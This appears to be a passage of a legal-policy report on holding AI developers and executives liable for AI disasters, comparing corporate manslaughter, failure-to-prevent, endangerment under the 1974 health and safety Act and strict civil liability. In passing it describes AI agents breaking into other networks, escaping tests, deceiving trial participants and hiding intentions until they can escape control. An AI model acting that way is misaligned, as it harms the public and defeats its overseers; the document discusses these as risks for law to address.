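Courts can convict an executive under American food and drug law for a violation the executive neither committed nor knew about. In *United States v Dotterweich* (1943), a company had shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs. The jury convicted its general manager but could not agree on a verdict for the company, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. In *United States v Park* (1975), inspectors had found rats in a warehouse belonging to a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. The chain's president had delegated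 the problem to staff he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so.

Slabe stresses that officers have a defence if they were powerless to prevent the violation. Under *Park*, an officer must produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution then has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The defence depends on what the officer could have done, so a job title alone should not lead to a conviction.

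These cases involved minor offences, and the president in *Park* paid a total of $250. Courts have since gone further. In 2016 an appeal court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives over a salmonella outbreak, though that is still far short of 25 years. It would be hard to justify a manslaughter sentence for someone whose only proven fault was holding a senior job and failing to stop something they knew nothing about.

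### The case for prosecuting AI executives

An executive sentenced to prison must serve the sentence personally, even if the developer pays the legal fees. The threat of prison matters most when the company is rich, or when its investors would accept a large fine to release a model before a competitor. An executive who might go to prison has a reason to delay the release even if the delay would cost the company more than any likely fine.

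A death may also be easier to trace to executives at an AI company than at a factory. If a small committee approves each major model, its members' names and the test results they read should be on record. Solaiman (2016) argues in *Corporate Manslaughter by Industrial Robots at Work* that it makes little sense to punish a robot instead of the people behind it. If a company releases a model despite a known fault, those people could be the four or five executives who approved it in one meeting.

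However, prosecutors may find it easier to convict someone more junior. At the North East London NHS trust, the jury acquitted the ward manager of manslaughter but convicted him of a safety offence, and no director stood trial. At an AI company, the equivalent could be the safety officer, who reads every alarming test result and whose name is on the assessment. If that person can only advise, a conviction would punish the wrong employee and make the job harder to fill. The defence in *Park* would protect a safety officer who had no power to stop a release, but it would also give safety officers a reason not to want that power.

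The threat of prison could discourage written warnings too. An engineer's email saying that a safeguard has failed may become the main evidence against whoever receives it, so managers may ask for bad news by telephone, or not ask for it at all. *Park* reduces the benefit of staying ignorant, because an executive can be guilty without having known. Parliament could do something similar less unfairly by requiring developers to record serious warnings and making it an offence for an executive to suppress one. An executive who received a warning, investigated it and made a reasonable decision should have a defence even if the decision proved wrong.

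An offence aimed at individuals would deal poorly with a failure spread across a company. In its 2006 reply, the government cited evidence that a large proportion of safety breaches came from faulty management systems rather than one person's actions. At OpenAI, for example, different teams saw different warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. Prosecutors looking for an individual to blame could charge whoever happened to make the last mistake.

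### The hospital case

The head of testing, who kept to the schedule despite her engineers' warning, is the obvious person to charge with gross negligence manslaughter. But the prosecution would have to prove that she personally owed the two patients a duty of care, and that the risk of death was obvious to a reasonable person who knew what she knew.

The Court of Appeal interpreted this strictly in *R v Rose* (2017). An optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly and so missed the signs of a condition that later killed him. The court quashed her conviction because the risk of death would have been obvious only if she had done the examination. The head of testing could similarly argue that she did not know the test was connected to the internet, even though she would have found out by checking. The earlier escape makes her position worse than the optometrist's, but an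 escape does not necessarily suggest that somebody will die. Even if American courts agreed to extradite her, she would probably be acquitted.

A British version of the Victorian offence would improve the prosecution's chances. Prosecutors could rely on the company's duty to the patients, and would need to prove only a high risk of serious injury or illness. A hacking agent loose on the internet might well create that risk. The head of the team would still have to be senior enough to count as an officer, which is uncertain because the team is small. The engineers would not be liable, because they were not officers and had reported the problem.

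The chief executive knew nothing about the warning. Under the Victorian offence, the prosecution would have to show that setting the schedule without requiring staff to report escapes fell far short of reasonable care. Under a rule like the one in *Park*, it could rely on the chief executive's power to stop the tests, and ignorance would not be a defence. Such a rule might be acceptable if the penalty were a modest fine. For a long prison sentence, it would be fairer to require proof that the chief executive had received the warning or had deliberately avoided hearing it.

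## Whether these offences suit an AI catastrophe

A catastrophe here means mass death, or damage on a comparable scale, from a single failure. An AI agent might shut down the electricity grid in winter, or a model might help someone spread a lethal virus. Corporate manslaughter convictions have mostly concerned one death each. The threat of conviction might still help prevent much larger disasters, but only if several claims about companies and trials are true, and the evidence for them is uneven.

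### The case for an offence of gross management failure

Large accidents usually have organisational causes. The failings behind the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster ran from the crew up to the board, and several teams at OpenAI had seen warning signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face. It therefore makes sense to punish the organisation as well as the person who made the last mistake.

Inquiries may exaggerate how often management failures cause disasters. Investigators who know that a disaster happened can nearly always find a warning that somebody should have taken more seriously, and nobody investigates the companies that ignored similar warnings and had no accident. An AI catastrophe might also have a technical cause that no manager could have discovered. But management failures don't have to cause every disaster to justify an offence, and they probably cause many.

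It is harder to show that the threat of conviction changes what companies decide. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 106 studies and found that laws had a small deterrent effect on companies. But according to a summary of the review by CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department programme, ten studies taken together showed no significant effect of punitive sanctions on crime by companies. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies and found that regulatory policy was the only single measure with a significant effect on companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations of measures deterred consistently.

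Punishment may work better than these figures suggest. The ten studies compared companies at one point in time, and prosecutors tend to pursue the worst offenders. Punished companies could therefore look worse than others even if punishment had improved them. Still, the research gives little support to a law that relies on prosecution alone. An offence would probably work better if inspectors also visited companies before anything went wrong.

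A trial can also expose evidence. Slabe expects a prosecution for failing to prevent AI harm to become a public "trial of the safeguards". The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, but prosecutors with a search warrant would not be bound by such an agreement. However, many companies plead guilty, which keeps most of the evidence out of court. A public inquiry can also compel witnesses, and often finishes sooner. The Grenfell inquiry published its final report in 2024, before prosecutors had received the full police files. The threat of a trial may also discourage companies from publishing frank accounts of their mistakes, like the one OpenAI published.

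Condemnation may also matter in itself. Slabe argues that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a conviction declares that the company did wrong. If gross carelessness killed ten thousand people, many of the bereaved would want a court to call it a crime, even if the conviction deterred no other company. This is a good reason to have the offence, and it does not depend on the research about deterrence. But it applies equally to builders and AI developers, and condemnation in itself does not prevent deaths. Deterrence is the most important claim for prevention, but it has the weakest evidence.

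### An offence that waits for a death

Corporate manslaughter requires a death, however careless the company was. Suppose a careless developer's AI agent moves through a hospital's network for an hour, and an engineer stops it before it changes anything. The developer has not committed the offence. If the agent had locked the staff out and a patient had died as a result, prosecutors could have charged the developer, although its managers would have behaved no worse.

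Luck of this kind matters more for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. A building firm that sends people onto unguarded roofs will probably injure someone before long, and a court can punish it after only one or two people have been hurt. An AI developer might have ten frightening incidents that kill nobody and an eleventh that kills thousands. The American law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, calls the smaller incidents "warning shots". A developer could not be convicted of corporate manslaughter for them, or of Slabe's offence unless the harm passed its threshold.

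The manslaughter offence gives a board some reason to investigate near misses, because a jury may treat an ignored one as evidence of a gross breach if someone later dies. That reason is weak for companies that underestimate the danger, since a board that thinks a disaster is unlikely also thinks a trial is unlikely. A more direct solution is an endangerment offence, which a company commits by creating a risk, whether or not anyone is harmed.

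### The deterrence trap

Economists often assume that a company will break the law if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, imagines a company that could gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8 per cent chance of getting caught. The fine would have to be at least $12.5 million to deter it. If the company owns only $10 million, no fine can deter it, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Coffee calls this the "deterrence trap".

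Coffee thought companies were unlikely to be punished because they could hide their crimes. The buyer of a toxic product, for instance, may never learn about the danger. Nobody could hide an AI catastrophe, but a careless decision would still rarely lead to punishment, because it would first have to cause a disaster and the prosecution would then have to win.

Suppose a developer is worth £500 billion and has to choose between releasing a model now and spending three more months on safety. Waiting would cost it £1 billion in profit, but would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The catastrophe would kill a million people. British government economists value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, which makes the total harm £2 trillion. Waiting would reduce the expected harm by a thousandth of that, or £2 billion, so waiting is worth the £1 billion cost.

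For the developer, however, releasing the model early adds only a 1 in 5,000 chance of conviction if prosecutors would win one case in five. To cancel out a gain of £1 billion from early release, the fine would have to be £5 trillion, ten times what the company is worth. The table shows the financial benefit of waiting under various penalties.

| Penalty after a catastrophe | Chance of conviction | Expected penalty avoided by waiting |
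|---|---|---|
| £20 million, the top of the present guideline range | 20% | £4,000 |
| £500 billion, everything the company owns | 20% | £100 million |
| £500 billion, everything the company owns | 100% | £500 million |
| £2 trillion, the full harm, if the company could pay it | 100% | £2 billion |

Only the last figure exceeds the cost of waiting, and no court could collect a fine that large. Better investigations and faster trials would not be enough, because even certain bankruptcy would be too weak a deterrent. Weil adds that a company that expects a disaster to bankrupt it has no financial reason to care how much larger the disaster might be.

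Executives have reasons besides fines to avoid a catastrophe. They do not want to kill a million people, and they might die themselves. But these motives exist whether or not Parliament creates an offence, and they have little effect on an executive who is sure that the model is safe.

Coffee's answer is to prosecute individuals as well as the company. Prosecutors can use the same evidence against both, and each defendant has a reason to testify against the others. The company's wealth does not limit the deterrent effect of prison, but in this example releasing the model early adds at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of imprisonment, which an ambitious executive could easily ignore.

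Coffee also discusses an "equity fine", which a company pays by issuing new shares instead of cash. Existing shareholders lose part of their stake, but the company keeps the money it needs to pay its staff. This reduces what Coffee calls "overspill", the tendency of large fines to hurt people who did nothing wrong. Forty years later, Coffee (2021) still favoured the idea, and argued that the big institutions that now own so many shares would have the power and the motive to make managers behave. An equity fine might work well after a disaster on the scale of the hospital case, but less well after a catastrophe, because the shares of the company responsible would probably be worth almost nothing.

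Punishing the decision to cut safety work is more promising than punishing the disaster. If inspectors had a one in five chance of catching the developer when it skipped the three months of safety work, a fine of £5 billion, only 1 per cent of the company's wealth, would cancel out the gain. This fine can be a thousand times smaller than one imposed after a disaster because the court does not have to wait for an event with a one in a thousand chance of happening.

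### Careful developers and disasters

A developer might follow the best practice in its industry and still cause a catastrophe, because nobody has yet found a reliable way to make advanced AI systems do what their developers intend. In Weil's example, someone uses a model with state-of-the-art safeguards to shut down a city's power grid. The model's developer would probably be acquitted of corporate manslaughter, and could also rely on the defence in Slabe's offence.

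Part of the problem is that courts ask a narrow set of questions. Weil points out that after a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the journey was worth the danger or required such a large car. A court might similarly ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, without considering whether it should have trained the model at all.

A jury might well decide that a company should have held back a model whose release its own testers had opposed. Jurors are less likely to object to building advanced AI in general, which Parliament has left lawful.

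Some of these acquittals would also be right. A company that took every reasonable precaution has not committed a gross failure, and convicting it of one would be unfair. Criminal law punishes blameworthy conduct, so protecting people from harm caused by careful developers requires rules that do not depend on blame. The law could make developers pay for any harm they cause, or require them to get a licence before training the most dangerous models.

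### When nobody can hold a trial

No court will try a company after human extinction. Weil makes this point about civil claims, and adds that a smaller disaster might also leave the legal system unable to function. The threat of a trial cannot deter a company that knows the trial will never happen.

British courts could probably still try a developer after a catastrophe on the scale of Covid-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom but stopped new jury trials in England and Wales for only about two months in 2020. Judging by past complicated cases, however, the police and prosecutors might need ten years to bring a charge. A foreign government might also refuse to hand over evidence or help to collect a fine, especially if it depended on the company's technology.

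This objection is therefore strongest for the worst disasters, which an offence could deter only by punishing a company for an earlier, smaller failure.

### Punishing the risk

Britain has had a broad endangerment offence for half a century. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public's health and safety, and breaching this duty is a crime even if nobody is injured.

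The leading example is a case that reached the Court of Appeal in the early 1990s, against the trustees of the Science Museum. Inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in two cooling towers on one of the museum's buildings. Nobody had caught the disease, and the trustees argued that the prosecution had not proved any actual risk to the public. The court upheld their conviction, holding that "risk" means a possibility of danger and that a narrower definition would seriously weaken the Act.

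Prosecutors do not have to prove that the employer could have foreseen the danger either. In *R. v EGS Ltd* (2009), a nine-year-old boy had leaned through a gap beside some electric gates and pressed a button on the inside. The gates opened and crushed him. The trial judge stopped the case against the company that had installed the electrical parts, because he thought the risk was unforeseeable and the company's work had too little connection with the accident. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision. It held that the prosecution needed to prove only that the company had exposed people to a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful, not that it had caused the boy's death.

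Foreseeability and causation would be two of the hardest issues in a manslaughter case about AI, so section 3 would make a prosecutor's work much easier. But the offence would be harder to prove after a near miss. Under *Chargot*, an injury is usually enough to show that there was a risk, but if nobody has been injured, the prosecution must identify the particular risk and prove that it existed.

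Under Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the employer must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The courts normally allow an employer to leave out a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. In the example of the three-month delay, waiting would cost £1 billion and prevent an expected £2 billion of harm. If the jury accepted those figures, the developer would have no defence.

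### Does section 3 already cover AI developers?

HSE, the workplace safety regulator, lists three conditions for section 3 to apply, none of which excludes software. There must be an employer or self-employed person, there must be a risk to the health or safety of someone outside their workforce, and the risk must arise from the way they run their business.

Suppose the developer in the hospital case runs its tests from an office in London. Its agent gets into the Leeds hospital's network, but an engineer stops it before it locks anyone out. The company is an employer, and testing agents is part of its business. Hospital staff could explain in court what would have happened to their patients if the computers had failed. Checking the internet connection would have taken a few minutes, so the company could hardly argue that the check was impracticable. The company would probably be guilty,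 even though no patient was harmed.

The misuse case is less clear. By selling a model with weak safeguards, the developer arguably exposes the public to the risk that a customer will make poison gas. But HSE's guidance stresses the employer's control over the place and conditions of the work, and a developer has no control over where or how a customer makes the gas. The developer would argue that the risk comes from the customer's crime and not from its own business. No court seems to have decided the point.

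A prosecution over a model that might escape human control would be even harder. Suppose half the experts at the trial put the chance of escape at one in a thousand, and the other half think the idea is absurd. To convict, the jury would have to be sure that the risk was not fanciful. Prosecutors could cite the statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But that statement is about AI in general, and the prosecution must prove a particular risk from this company's conduct.

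Section 3 is also limited in scope, however strong the evidence. It protects health and safety, so it would not cover an agent that only stole data or emptied bank accounts. It may not apply at all to a developer whose staff and servers are abroad.

Section 6 of the same Act could sometimes help with foreign models, because it requires anyone who designs, imports or supplies an article for use at work to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe. The government said in a ministerial answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that this duty applies to AI software and that suppliers must devise tests good enough to demonstrate safety. A British company that imported a model to run factory machinery might therefore commit an offence if it had not tested the model properly. However, a minister's answer does not bind the courts, and the Act's definition of an article fits a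 robot better than a chatbot.

### Who would enforce it?

No British safety inspectorate is tasked with monitoring AI laboratories. In *AI and HSE's regulatory remit*, HSE describes its role as regulating AI that affects safety in the workplaces it covers, or that forms part of products for use at work. Local councils enforce the 1974 Act in most offices, so Camden Council might be responsible for a laboratory in King's Cross.

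Under HSE's *Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974*, inspectors give priority to major hazards such as construction and the nuclear industry. They generally leave the safety of consumer products to other authorities, but can investigate if the risk is high or the interests of justice require it. In an emergency, they can issue a notice prohibiting a dangerous activity, even one that is another authority's responsibility if that authority lacks the power to act or cannot act in time. HSE could therefore order a British developer to stop a test that was about to kill someone, but it would first have to find out about the test and understand it.

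HSE plans to publish guidance on AI in 2026/27 and to consult on changes to the rules for reporting injuries and dangerous incidents at work. If Parliament extended those rules to escaped AI agents, inspectors would learn about near misses that a developer can now keep secret.

The penalties would need to change too. Courts can impose unlimited fines under section 3, but the sentencing guideline for safety offences was not written for catastrophes. Judges consider how serious an injury the company risked and how likely it was, and a one in a thousand chance of killing a million people would probably count as unlikely. For a large company with high culpability, the starting point would then be £540,000. The judge could increase this because so many people were at risk, but the fine needed in the earlier example was over 9,000 times the starting point.

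A specialist regulator might do better. ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024) describes how Britain's nuclear regulator prosecuted the company that runs the country's largest nuclear site. Sellafield's approved security plan required authorised testers to check its computer systems every year. The company failed to arrange some of these checks and pleaded guilty to three offences. The regulator had no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses, but it could still prosecute because the offence was failing to follow the plan.

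A similar offence for AI developers would be much easier to prove than a breach of section 3. Prosecutors would compare what the company did with what its approved plan required, and the jury would not have to choose between experts with opposite views about extinction. However, the regulator would have to understand AI well enough to reject a weak plan, and a company might not follow its plan even after the regulator approved it. Sellafield's failings lasted four years despite the regulator's interventions.

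Any endangerment offence could also make companies more secretive, because reporting a near miss would mean confessing to a crime. Parliament could reduce this problem by protecting a company from prosecution over an incident it reported promptly, unless it had been grossly careless. It could also make concealment a separate offence with a heavier penalty. A developer would then have a financial reason to report an incident, but only if it thought inspectors might otherwise find out.

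### Making developers pay for the risk

Weil would rely mainly on civil law. In the United States, someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries this causes, however careful they were. Weil argues that developing advanced AI is abnormally dangerous in the same way. Under this rule, even a careful developer would have to pay for a disaster its AI caused, and no court would need to decide which precautions were reasonable. The developer, which knows its models better than any regulator does, would decide that itself.

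Strict liability for actual harm does not by itself solve the deterrence trap, since a company that cannot pay a £2 trillion fine cannot pay £2 trillion in compensation either. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes awarding punitive damages, meaning damages beyond what the victim lost, after smaller incidents. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial tricks people into taking part, and some of them suffer serious side effects. The developer can afford to compensate them. But it also took the risk that a system capable of such deception would do something far worse, and Weil would make it pay for that risk too. Weil would allow these damages even if nobody at the company had been malicious or reckless.

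Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one victim's share:

$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large for the developer to pay for, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer made its decision. *C<sub>P</sub>* is the victim's ordinary compensation, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total compensation the developer should have expected to owe. *E<sub>P</sub>* measures how far precautions against the victim's injury would also reduce the risk of those disasters, and *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

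Suppose the system created a one in a million chance of human extinction. Eight billion lives at £2 million each come to £16 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is £16 billion, which is *N*. A patient who is owed £1 million, out of an expected total of £10 million, would receive a tenth of *N*, or £1.6 billion, in punitive damages. If the precautions that would have protected the patient were half as useful against extinction as the average, the award would fall to £800 million. Weil proposes paying part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

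These results depend almost entirely on *N*. An expert estimate of one in ten million for the chance of extinction would reduce the award by nine tenths, and an estimate of zero would reduce it to nothing. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause each kind of catastrophe and how likely it would be to try, then letting the jury choose from the range of reasonable estimates. Tests of what a model can do are improving, but testing what it would do is much harder, especially if it can recognise a test.

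The proposal also needs enough smaller incidents that serve as warnings. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most £10 billion per incident. If there are 1,000 smaller incidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm of up to £10 trillion, more than enough for the million deaths. If there are only ten, the damages can cover £100 billion, a twentieth of the harm. An AI system that hid its intentions until it could escape human control might provide no warning. Weil accepts that a government that expected few warnings might have to approve models before release, as it does with medicines.

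A warning shot leads to damages only if somebody sues, and Hugging Face did not. If an agent's escape harms nobody, nobody has a claim. In either situation, a prosecutor can bring a case under section 3 if the escape created a risk to health or safety. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) acknowledges that a court may be unable to collect damages from a foreign developer, and that the threat of damages has little influence on governments, which may build or use dangerous systems themselves.

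Claimants would have an easier task than prosecutors, because they would need to prove only that an AI system probably caused the harm. Even under ordinary negligence law, AI's opacity may be less of an obstacle than it seems. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data.

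Critics of strict liability worry that it would hold back useful AI. Weil replies that it would do so only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, which is when society should want developers to slow down. His argument assumes that developers and their customers receive most of the benefits. If a model helps find a cure for a disease, millions of patients who never paid the developer may benefit. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but earned only part of the benefit might abandon a project that was worth the risk. Slabe, who rejects strict liability in criminal law, is sympathetic to it in civil law.

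Britain could not adopt Weil's proposal without legislation. English courts award punitive damages only in a few situations, such as when a defendant calculated that breaking the law would be profitable. English law also imposes strict liability for some dangerous things that escape from land, but this does not cover personal injuries.

### Four designs and four harms

The table applies each design to a developer that works in Britain and assumes that the courts can still function. Slabe's clause represents failure to prevent, section 3 represents endangerment, and Weil's proposal represents strict civil liability.

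| | One death | A near miss | Mass death through misuse | Mass death caused by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate manslaughter | Conviction possible if the breach was gross and senior management played a substantial part | No offence | Conviction unlikely, because the developer probably owed no duty of care and the user chose to kill | Conviction possible, but no affordable fine would match the harm |
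| Failure to prevent | Conviction likely unless the developer proves reasonable precautions | No offence unless the incident passes the threshold for serious harm | Conviction possible if the model materially contributed; depends on the safeguards | Conviction likely unless the developer proves reasonable precautions; fine limited by its wealth |
| Endangerment | Conviction likely unless the developer proves that doing more was not reasonably practicable | Conviction possible if prosecutors can prove a risk to health or safety | Uncertain, because the risk may not arise from the developer's business; inspectors could act before anyone died if it does | Conviction possible before or after the deaths; an earlier fine could be large enough to deter and still affordable |
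| Strict civil liability | Full compensation, however careful the developer was | Punitive damages if someone suffered harm and sues; otherwise nothing | Compensation if the misuse was foreseeable, up to what the developer and its insurers can pay | Compensation however careful the developer was, up to what it and its insurers can pay |
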